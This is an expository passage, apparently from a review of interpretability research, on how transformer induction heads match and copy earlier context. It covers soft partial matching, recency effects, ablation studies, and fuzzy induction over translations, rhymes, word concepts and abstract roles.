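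The first layer has $k$ copying heads. One copies the token one place back, another the token two places back, and so on up to $k$ places. The heads depend only on position, and they work in parallel, unlike the chain of previous-token heads in the artificial-language model. After this layer, every position contains its own token and the $k$ tokens before it.

The second layer has a single matching head, which compares the last $k$ tokens of the text with the $k$ tokens before each candidate position. Every agreement adds to that position's score. The head then applies the softmax and copies the token at each position in proportion to the attention it receives. The resulting probability of a token $m$ is

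$$p(m) = \frac{\dfrac{e^{\kappa}}{V} + \sum_j e^{w_j}\,[x_j = m]}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_j e^{w_j}}, \qquad w_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,[x_{j-r} = x_{n-r+1}]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_n$ is the current token, and $j$ runs over the positions up to $n$ that have $k$ ordinary tokens before them.
- A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.
- $\beta_r$ is the weight of an agreement $r$ places before the candidate. For $r = 1$, the head compares the current token with the token just before $x_j$.
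- $w_j$ is the overlap, the sum of the weights for all the places that agree.
- $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.
- $\kappa$ is the score of a special token at the beginning of the sequence. If there is no such token, both terms with $e^\kappa$ disappear.

With $k = 1$ and no beginning-of-sequence token, this is the two-head circuit with a finite match score, and $\beta_1$ is the score we earlier called $b$.

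### The same heads can follow different rules

Consider a context of two tokens, again without a beginning-of-sequence token. Suppose there are eight candidate positions in the text. At one of them, both context tokens match and the next token was B. At three, only the latest token matches, and C came next each time. At the other four, neither token matches, and D came next. (A real text would have more candidates, which we leave out to keep the sums short.)

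With weights of 2 for the latest token and 1 for the earlier one, B gets $e^{2+1} \approx 20.1$, C gets $3e^2 \approx 22.2$ and D gets 4. Dividing by the total of 46.3 gives probabilities of 0.43 for B and 0.48 for C. With weights of 4 and 3, the corresponding numbers are 1,097, 164 and 4, so B gets 0.87 and C only 0.13. Other weights produce still other rules:

| Weight of latest token | Weight of earlier token | B | C | D |
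|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| very large | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| very large | very large | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the unigram prediction, the second the bigram prediction and the last the trigram prediction. Copying what followed the longest match gives B, while counting bigrams gives C. The same arrangement of heads can follow either rule, depending on two numbers.

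Only the weight of the earlier token affects the choice between B and C. Both have the factor $e^{\beta_1}$, which cancels, so the ratio of B to C is $e^{\beta_2}/3$. B becomes more likely than C once $\beta_2$ exceeds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The weight of the latest token determines how much probability is left for D.

A circuit diagram is therefore not enough to predict whether the circuit would favour B or C here. Even if we found two copying heads and a matching head in a model and confirmed every connection between them by patching, we would still need to measure how much each agreement adds to the score.

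### Smoothing without a separate rule

Partial matches also help with a problem that older language models solved by smoothing. We can see how in the simplest case, $k = 1$. A position where the current token matches has weight $e^{\beta}$, and any other position has weight 1. For a token $m$, let $N_{\text{match}}(m)$ and $N_{\text{other}}(m)$ be the number of times it occurs at each kind of position. Then

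$$e^{\beta} N_{\text{match}}(m) + N_{\text{other}}(m) = (e^{\beta} - 1)\,N_{\text{match}}(m) + N_{\text{all}}(m)$$

where $N_{\text{all}}(m)$ is their sum. The right-hand side is a mixture of bigram and unigram counts. In C A B D C A with a match score of 2, the head's attention is equivalent to 52% of the bigram prediction, which is all B, and 48% of the unigram frequencies. That gives B the 60% we calculated earlier.

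With larger $k$, the circuit mixes predictions from contexts of every length up to $k$. This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a method from 1980 that adds up n-gram predictions in fixed proportions, except that the circuit's proportions depend on the text. If the full context has occurred often, it dominates. If it has never occurred, its term is zero and the prediction comes from the shorter contexts. The circuit also counts matches with gaps, so it gives some weight to a place where the earlier token matches but the latest one doesn't. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing uses only unbroken runs that end at the current token.

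The beginning-of-sequence token provides a second kind of smoothing. In the construction, it contributes equally to every token in the vocabulary, whatever the rest of the text contains. If the weights are very large and equal to $\beta$, and $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha V)$, the probabilities approach

$$p(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha V}$$

Here $N$ is the number of full matches and $N(m)$ is the number of those followed by $m$. The pseudo-count $\alpha$ treats every possible follower as if it had already appeared $\alpha$ times. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the add-one estimate from the Markov chain task.

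With a vocabulary of five tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the beginning-of-sequence token gets as much attention as five full matches. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it would get as much as 50,000 full matches, and a token that had followed the only full match would have a probability of 0.004%. To raise that probability to about 50%, $\alpha$ would have to be about 1/50,000. By contrast, a head that attends to the default token in the models of Elhage and colleagues writes almost nothing, so the prediction depends on other components.

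### Tests on trained transformers

The construction proves that a transformer can combine matches in this way, and the researchers then tested whether training leads to the same solution. The task used five symbols, and each symbol depended on the previous two, giving 25 possible contexts. In one version, the next-symbol probabilities for each context were chosen independently at random. In the other, contexts with the same latest symbol tended to have similar probabilities, so matching that symbol alone helped predict the next one.

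The researchers compared the hand-built circuit with a trained transformer of the same simplified design and with a standard two-layer transformer, which had MLPs and a 64-dimensional stream. They measured how far each model's predictions were from the true probabilities.

In the version with unrelated contexts, the circuit with weights of 100 behaved like plain trigram counting and did badly on short sequences, where most contexts had hardly occurred. Adding a beginning-of-sequence token brought it close to the best possible predictions. Without that token, the circuit came close if its weights suited the sequence length. The researchers' approximate formula gives a best weight of about 2.0 for 64 symbols and 4.4 for 1,024. Longer sequences contain more full matches, so the head can attend more strictly to them. Trained transformers did about as well as the circuit, with or without the token.

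When contexts were related, all three kinds of model did about equally well, and clearly better than adding any fixed pseudo-count. The hand-built circuit used in this comparison had only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, yet it performed about as well as fully trained transformers. This is good evidence that partial matching accounts for most of the transformers' performance on this task.

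The attention patterns are consistent with this. In the first layer, one head attended one place back and another two places back. In the standard transformer too, the matching head gave most of its attention to full matches and some to partial ones. Training also gave the latest symbol more weight than the earlier one. This fits the task, because contexts that shared the latest symbol had similar probabilities, while those that shared only the earlier one generally did not. The researchers don't claim that the learned weights are optimal.

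The paper's setting, with five symbols and two layers, is far simpler than a language model, and the paper leaves natural text and larger models to future work. Which earlier tokens matter also varies between natural texts, but the weights $\beta_r$ are the same for every text. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes related experiments in which transformers were given a mix of examples with different dependencies and learned to select the relevant distance from the examples themselves, which the soft-matching circuit can't do alone.

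### First, last or all of them

If two earlier contexts match equally well, the estimator gives them the same weight, wherever they are in the text, but real heads often give one more weight than the other.

The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports a small recency bias in a two-layer attention-only model. The test sequences contained random tokens in the pattern A B … A C … A, with 2,000 samples for each position of the second A. The model gave B and C about the same probability when both were far from the end. When the second A was within four tokens of the last one, the probability of C was clearly higher, while that of B stayed about the same.

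The induction head attended more to later positions even in random text without repeats, and the effect remained when the author removed the position embeddings. The proposed explanation is that most first-layer heads spread their attention widely and so write an average of many unrelated vectors, which shrinks as the number of vectors grows. For random vectors of length 1, the average has a typical length of 0.71 at position 2 and 0.14 at position 50. The induction head's score seems to depend on this length. If so, the preference for recent tokens is a by-product of averaging, and it is unclear whether it helps the model.

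Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found larger differences between heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in layer 15 (counting from 0). Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 mostly to the first, while head 4 divided its attention roughly equally among all the repetitions. Head 7 also attended to all of them, but to the tokens around each match as well as the one that followed it.

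These differences had little effect on what the heads would copy, because the same token came next in every repetition. To create a conflict, Saanum and Schulz scrambled the order of the tokens in the third repetition. Heads 4 and 7 then gave that repetition almost no attention. Another test used three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times in mixed order. At first head 7 attended to all the versions, but later it mainly attended to earlier copies of the current one.

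Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head learns as it goes, perhaps from a signal about prediction errors. A head that matches several tokens could explain much of the same behaviour without such a signal. In a scrambled phrase, the tokens before each match usually differ, so the overlap is smaller and the head attends less. The experiment measured only attention and doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

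### Removing the heads that supply context

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, followed this up by running ablations in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They arranged eight random tokens in four fixed orders and repeated each order eight times, in random succession. Because a token could be followed by a different one in each order, counting bigrams was not enough to predict the next token. For example, in the orders "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", the token after c is a in the second order and b in the third.

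Matching two tokens would usually be enough here. If one token directly follows another in one random order of eight, the chance that it also does so in a second random order is only 1 in 8. The researchers also built a harder version in which the orders appeared in recurring sequences. In that version, the model needed information from further back to predict the first token of the next order.

All three models learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the text alone. The researchers used repeated random tokens to identify each model's induction heads, then checked whether these heads attended to followers from the right order. Some heads in later layers, which the researchers call adaptive, learned to do so over the course of a sequence. Static induction heads, in earlier layers, attended to followers from any order. The standard test on repeated random tokens hardly distinguishes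 the two types of head or the versions of the copying rule.

When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, but the experiment removed static and adaptive heads together, so it doesn't measure what each type contributes.

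The researchers then looked for the heads that give an adaptive induction head information about which followers are relevant. They trained probes to determine, from a single head's output, whether the current order was the same as the previous one. For several heads, the probes were over 90% accurate. One of these heads, head 4 in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attended from every token to the one before it, like the previous-token head of the two-head circuit.

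With that head removed, head 3 in layer 14 still mostly attended to followers, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick those from the right order. If the removed head had supplied only the identity of the previous token, later induction heads should have had more trouble finding followers of any kind. The chain of heads in *In-Context Language Learning* may explain this result. By layer 13, the previous position contains information about the tokens before it as well as its own. A head that attends one place back can pass that information on, while other heads presumably supply the previous token itself. We therefore can't tell from a head's attention pattern which information it moves.

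Removing all the heads whose output revealed the order with more than 85% accuracy sharply reduced the models' accuracy and the induction heads' attention to the right followers. Removing random heads again had a much smaller effect. The researchers report similar results for four other models, from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

They then tried ordinary sentences. In one, the narrator describes visiting the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then realising, on seeing the Alamo, how much they liked "San". An adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio", while a static head in layer 2 attended about equally to both cities. The pattern held on average across 32 prompts. A longer exact match can't explain the choice in this example, because the words just before the last "San" don't match those before either earlier mention, and the useful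 clue, the Alamo, is several words back.

### Longer matches in novels

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from four novels and measured the lift of a match, a ratio that indicates how much extra attention the match attracts. In 107 heads, a one-token match had a lift of at least 3, and in 101 of these the lift grew by a factor of at least 1.5 as the match got longer.

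The lift in attention to earlier copies of the current token, averaged over many heads, was 1.72 for a one-token match, 3.80 for two tokens and 6.08 for three. The second matching token multiplies the lift by about 2.2 and the third by about 1.6. In the soft-matching formula, these factors would correspond to weights of roughly 0.8 and 0.5, far below the very large weights that produce exact n-gram counting. The comparison is rough because the average includes heads with quite different functions.

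Oskin then selected 16 heads whose attention was especially useful for predicting the next token. At each position, he took the earlier occurrence of the current token that these heads attended to and copied the token after it. This predicted Mistral-7B's top choice better than copying after the latest occurrence, a random one, or one followed by the token that most often came next. The best text-only rules achieved little more than half of the heads' improvement over a simple word-based predictor. These results measure how well the heads' attention predicts the output, not how much the model depends on those heads.

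The rule of choosing the occurrence with the longest exact match agreed with the heads only about half the time. In about a tenth of all cases, the heads disagreed with the rule and were right. The occurrence they selected in those cases usually shared no preceding tokens with the current context, so their success must have depended on something other than a longer exact match.

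## Fuzzy and abstract induction

Exact matching can't explain how a model continues a translation, because the words it needs may not occur earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models also follow a looser rule:

$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \;\rightarrow\; [B]$$

Each starred token only has to resemble its unstarred counterpart. Suppose a text contains "The cat sleeps" and then a French version that begins with "Le". "The" resembles "Le" and "cat" resembles "chat", so the loosened rule predicts "chat".

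The rule is hard to test because it doesn't specify what resemblance means. Take the text "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in". If only identical tokens match, the rule predicts "France", which followed the earlier "in". If Tokyo resembles Paris because both are capitals, it predicts "Japan". If any larger place can be the counterpart to France, it could predict "Asia". Someone can probably find a resemblance that fits any output, so a fair test requires researchers to decide what counts as a match before they see the model's output.

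In the two-head circuit, the induction head's QK circuit determines how closely A* has to resemble A, and its OV circuit determines how B* becomes B. A head can be loose in matching A* to A but strict in mapping B* to B, or the reverse.

### Translation and pattern matching

Olsson and colleagues illustrated the loosened rule with heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They compared a head that copies literally with two that do more:

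| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

All three are induction heads under the behavioural definition, since they copy repeated random tokens. On a passage in English, French and German, the translation head attends from each word to the earlier translation of the word that should come next. Its attention jumps around a little because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. The head doesn't always raise the logit of the right translation, although on balance it helps. Olsson and colleagues guess that this is because later layers have to process its output first.

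The pattern-matching head was tested on an artificial text in which every line followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and a number for that template. "January bird" and "April fish" follow the same template, while "grey bird" follows another. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the "April fish" line, even though the "grey bird" line shares a word with the current one. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines.

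This was a fair test of the loosened rule, because the researchers had defined the templates in advance and matching on the word "bird" would have led to the wrong line. But the test covers one head and one kind of text, and Olsson and colleagues call their examples anecdotal. They claim only that such heads make it plausible that induction plays a wider role.

Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why a head that copies random tokens might also translate. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as repeating an English sentence is a translation from English into English. Or the head could copy literally when it reads the tokens directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent may have similar representations. They could not check either explanation against the weights, because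 the model has MLPs.

### Matching on features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later made the second explanation more precise by describing an induction head in terms of three residual stream features for any property X. The first is active when the current token has X, and the second, prev(X), is active when the previous token had it. The third, say(X), makes the model output something with that property. The QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one, and the OV circuit turns X into say(X).

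If X is "the token is 'Durs'", this is the ordinary two-head circuit. But X could also be "the word is a month" or "the word rhymes with 'dream'". The circuit stays the same, and X determines what counts as a resemblance.

To find out which features a head matches, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the attention score into pairs of features. If $a_p(i)$ is the activation of feature $p$ at position $i$ and $f_p$ is its direction, then

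$$x_i \approx \sum_p a_p(i)\, f_p, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{p,\,q} a_p(i)\, a_q(j)\; f_p^\top W_{QK}\, f_q$$

where $i$ is the current position and $j$ is the earlier one. (The full formula also has a bias term and an error term for whatever the features fail to capture.) Each term in the second sum shows how much one pair of features contributes to the score, and the largest terms suggest why the head attends where it does.

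Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The feature pairs suggest a looser match than literal copying, even though "Aunt" and "Sally" are both exact repeats. The relevant heads seem to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

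Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the model's heads made the model stop copying "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts instead. This is causal evidence that the match depends on that feature in this prompt. It also implies that the same heads should give some attention to "Bob" if the text also mentions "Uncle Bob", which the literal rule doesn't imply.

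The match can have several parts. When the aunt's name was "Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", one pair of features linked "Mary" to the token after an earlier "Mary". Another pair linked the two mentions as names of an aunt or uncle. The first is exact induction and the second is fuzzy, and both added to the same attention scores.

### A head that matches rhymes

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in the same model on a wide range of text. To find induction heads, they calculated prefix-matching scores on ordinary text instead of random tokens. They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers tended to match more loosely. The score counts only exact matches, so it can miss a fuzzy head or rank it too low.

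Depth is only a rough guide to how abstract an induction head is across models. In the model that Olsson and colleagues studied, the translation head was in layer 7 and the literal copying head in layer 21. They give two different layers for the pattern-matching head, 8 and 26, so that head isn't useful evidence either way.

One of the fuzzy heads that Luger and colleagues describe is active in poetry. It also performs ordinary induction, for example when "I'm" occurs a second time. But in the poem they show, its strongest attention was from "gleam", a word that had not appeared before, to the newline after "dream".

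The feature pairs explain this choice. The main feature at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main feature at the newline represented a newline after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit was much simpler and turned "the current token is a newline" into "say newline". The head was therefore predicting that the line would end after "gleam", as it had after "dream".

In the loosened rule, A* is "dream", A is "gleam", and both B* and B are a newline. All the looseness is in the QK circuit. Once the head has attended to the newline, it copies that token just as a literal induction head does.

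Luger and colleagues worked out what "gleam" and "dream" had in common after seeing the head attend, so the example alone doesn't test the rule. But the labels suggest a test. "Theme" has the "ee" sound without the letters "ea", and "bread" has the letters without the sound. If the head matches sounds, it should attend from "gleam" to a newline after "theme" more than to one after "bread". Researchers should also be able to remove the sound feature from the key, as Kamath and colleagues did with the aunts.

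Other heads matched words across languages, words with their opposites, and "aunt" with "uncle". Some matched by structure, for instance by linking the first item of one list to the first item of another. No single definition of similarity covers all of these, since opposites differ in meaning and list items may share only their position.

### A head without a clear description

Some matches are harder to describe than a rhyme. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. A small group of heads carried "B" to the end of the prompt. They attended to the right option because it had "correct answer" features, and attended more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed these features at option B and added them at A or C, and they report that the results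 confirmed the mechanism.

Luger and colleagues examined one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text. None of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped label the sentiment of a text and continue a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied the content of the token the head attended to. The QK circuit seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use such content.

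The features that carried this match differed from case to case. For example, a multiple-choice query never occurred together with a sentiment key, so the head might have been performing several separate functions. To check this, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content of some kind. They were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so the head's weights bring together features that are represented separately in the rest of the model.

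This supports the researchers' best guess, that the head does one general job. But they had examined only a handful of cases and said they did not have "a crisp enough hypothesis" to validate. With an exact description of the head, they could have checked every example in the data for exceptions.

If the head attends to a token and the model then uses it, the token was "relevant" in some sense. A description of the head as simply attending to relevant tokens can't be wrong, so it doesn't predict where the head will attend in a new text. The rhyme description is better because people can judge whether two words rhyme without looking inside the model.

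### Copying words and copying tokens

The poetry head matches A loosely and copies B exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy B loosely. These concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, while token induction heads copy one token at a time.

The difference shows up in words with several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers built prompts that contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", a newline, the same random tokens and a final "w". The model should continue with "ax". They also made a corrupted copy of each prompt, with different tokens in the first half, so there was no earlier "waxwing" to copy.

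They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and patched it into the same position in the corrupted prompt. If the head copies only the next token, it contributes "w", which is in the prompt anyway. If "ax" becomes more likely as well, the head probably carried information about the rest of the word. The concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other terms from a dataset of facts:

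$$\text{concept copying} = \operatorname{average}\big[\,P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\,\big]$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the term. For the token copying score, they put random tokens in place of the term and measured the probability of the first one.

Feucht and colleagues calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The scores were uncorrelated, and the heads that ranked highest on one seldom ranked highest on the other. Concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered, with many in late layers. As a check, they measured how much a head could raise the probability of the second of several random tokens. The largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real terms, so concept heads don't just copy any two tokens in a row.

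The two types of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B was repeating a phrase and the next word was "windowpane" (tokenized as "window", "p", "ane"), the token heads attended to "window", while the concept heads attended to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word. A head's token copying score correlated with its attention to the next token (0.63), and its concept copying score correlated with its attention to the end of the word (0.44).

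The standard prefix-matching score counts only attention to the next token, so it underrates heads that attend to the end of a word. These heads aren't fully separate from token heads, though. One of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7B also attended to word endings, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next unit, whether that is a token or a word.

### Removing one type of head

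To find out what each type does, the researchers gave the models lists of ten words followed by a second list to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. In another version, both lists consisted of random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages on unrelated text. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

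| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little effect |
| Copying random tokens | little effect | accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. This resembles a theory that people read by two routes, one through sounds and another through meanings. Some people with brain injuries lose the first route and keep the second, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

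Feucht and colleagues selected the concept heads for copying whole words, using prompts that repeat the same word exactly, and found that these heads were also necessary for translating words. They took the translation pairs and the synonyms from two existing datasets, so they could not fit the definition of similarity to the models' answers.

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, removing concept heads also hurt the tasks that depend on meaning much more than it hurt the others, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, though the experiments don't show whether this is the reason. When the researchers used only single-token words, the difference between the two types of head was weaker but still visible, so some of the original difference may come from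 word length.

In tests on longer texts, removing 32 token heads led Llama-2-7B to paraphrase a sentence instead of repeating it word for word. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times", but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a shorter way to build the same list. The researchers chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, so these examples illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

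Another experiment tested whether concept heads carry meanings separately from language. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish into Italian. They patched these into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and the model produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads had supplied the word's meaning, which the rest of the model expressed in Chinese.

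Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a series of examples demonstrates, such as giving antonyms, had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the original word into English instead of Russian. The two groups of heads overlap somewhat, since the head with the highest concept copying score in each Llama model also had the highest function-vector score.

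The starred tokens only partly explain translation. Concept heads provide the meaning that B* and B share, and function-vector heads help determine which language B should be in.

### Induction over roles

A pattern can also depend on the relations between words, whatever the words mean. The sequence "cat sun cat, pen hat pen, dog car" follows an ABA pattern. The last word of each complete group repeats the first, so the next word should be "dog". In an ABB pattern, the last word repeats the second, so "car" would follow "dog car".

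In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B on such patterns, using random English tokens. No token appeared in more than one group, so the model could not find the answer by looking up what had followed the same token in an earlier group. After two examples, it answered correctly 95% of the time.

The researchers propose that three groups of heads solve the task in sequence:

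1. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers attend from the last word of each example to its earlier copy. At the second "cat", they record that this word repeats the first one in its group.
2. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each example, and carry forward the prediction that the next word should repeat the first.
3. Retrieval heads in later layers use that prediction to attend to "dog" and copy it.

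Here "resemblance" means playing the same role in the pattern. Yang and colleagues fixed this when they designed the task, and they found a clever way to separate the role from the word itself. They compared the prompt above with this one:

sun cat cat, hat pen pen, car dog

This is an ABB pattern, so the correct answer is again "dog". Now suppose we patch a head's output from this prompt into the first one. If the head carries the word "dog", the answer should stay the same. If it carries the instruction "repeat the second word", the first prompt should continue with "car", which was not the right answer to either prompt. The researchers measured the change in the difference between the two logits:

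$$s = (z'_{\text{car}} - z'_{\text{dog}}) - (z_{\text{car}} - z_{\text{dog}})$$

where the primed logits come from the patched run.

Patches at the last words of the examples had this effect in early layers, and patches at the end of the prompt had it in the middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same pattern but the words in the last group swapped. Patches between these prompts worked in later layers. The order of the three effects fits the proposed sequence.

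For each of the three groups, removing the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same result. They conclude that the three groups are necessary and sufficient. This is strong evidence for these two patterns in this model, although they averaged each patching score over only 20 prompts and used the heads least likely to matter as controls.

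The heads' outputs were most similar when two words had the same role, but the outputs also retained some information about the word itself, so the heads don't represent roles in a completely abstract way. Yang and colleagues suggest this might help explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

Symbolic induction heads were mostly not ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in the model, patching scores for symbolic induction correlated only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, compared with 0.82 with function-vector scores. Olsson and colleagues had shown that a single head can both copy random tokens and match abstract patterns. The two findings are compatible, because a few heads can do both even if most abstract heads don't copy literally. But we can't assume that a model's abstract heads are among those with high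 prefix-matching scores.

### Learning abstract tasks with little copying

Abstract heads could still depend on literal copying if a model has to learn exact induction first and then adapt it to looser matches. Feucht and colleagues found some support for this in OLMo-2-7B, where several of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

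Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training models with much less incentive to copy. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text. One learned in the ordinary way. For the other, which they call Hapax, they ignored the loss on every token that exact induction could predict:

$$\text{ignore } x_j \text{ if } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some earlier } i$$

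For example, the model gets no credit for predicting "ley" the second time "Durs" and "ley" occur together. Such cases made up 31.7% of the training tokens.

The method greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the Hapax model with 13.3%. For a control model, the researchers ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. It scored 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training data did not cause the drop.

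Şahin and colleagues then gave both models five examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, and asked for another answer. In some tasks, the correct answer could also appear in the examples by chance, so a model might get it right by copying. They therefore ran a second version that excluded such examples. At the end of training, average accuracy on 34 tasks was:

| | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
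|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Examples without the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary model on the standard version and better on the stricter version. Both models learned the tasks at about the same point in training. The Hapax model still developed concept heads and function-vector heads, and the function-vector heads still mattered for these tasks.

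The researchers also tried a version that ignored loosely matching pairs, meaning tokens whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.3, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This excluded 52.5% of the training tokens. On the stricter version of the tasks, the resulting model still beat the ordinary one in 16 of the 26 tasks with a clear difference, although it did worse on the standard version.

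These results make it unlikely that a model has to become good at literal copying before it can learn abstract tasks, but they don't show that abstract heads can develop without any exact matching. The Hapax model kept some ability to copy, and one of its heads still scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads may use their output for matching even when training does little to encourage it.

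The tasks were also hard for models of this size. On translation, for example, the ordinary model scored 4.3% and the Hapax model 6.1%. A pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends, but the dependence might differ for abilities that appear only in much larger models.

The same experiment casts doubt on one reason for linking the two abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, and found that this difference rises suddenly as induction heads form. Şahin and colleagues found the same jump in their ordinary model, but not when they included only tokens that exact copying could not predict. The measure seems to capture mostly literal copying, so the jump is weak evidence of when a model learns anything more abstract.

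### Can the loosened rule be wrong?

The main objection to the loosened rule is that it explains too much. If we can choose any kind of resemblance, the rule fits translation, rhyme, multiple-choice answers and patterns of arbitrary words, but it would also have fitted most of the wrong answers. Suppose Llama-3-70B had continued "dog car" with "car" after two ABA examples. We could have said that it was repeating the most recent word, as each example does if we ignore the middle word.

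*In-Context Algebra* (2025) raises a similar concern about the study of in-context learning. It asks whether all such learning is fuzzy copying at different levels of abstraction, or whether models also develop other strategies. The transformers in that study learned ordinary copying and a fuzzy form that uses the commutative law. If the text has given the result of combining x with y, the model can copy that result when the question combines y with x. This match is loose but completely specified, so we can predict which earlier results the model should copy. If we also called every other way of solving the problems "fuzzy copying", we would learn nothing from the term about how the model works.

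One reply is that features can specify the match. For a given head, we could replace "A* resembles A" with a list of weighted feature pairs. The list would predict where the head attends in a new text, and we could test it by removing a feature, as in the case of Aunt Sally. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a similar approach, dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into interpretable parts. Some represent categories of meaning, and others represent which items in a text belong together.

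In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to learn such pairs directly from attention patterns. Some of the matches they found were quite specific. One involved surnames, another syllables in words that start with C or K, and a third words for directions. Using more than about a thousand induction features hardly improved the results.

But the features reproduced the original attention patterns accurately only when too many of them were active at once. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that simple pairs of features may not be enough, and describe the work as preliminary. So the reply works for some individual matches, but nobody has yet listed all the matches for a fuzzy induction head in a large model.

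A clear label for a head can still be wrong near the limits of the range it describes. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A list of features for single pairs of positions also omits how "dream" competes for attention with the other lines of the poem.

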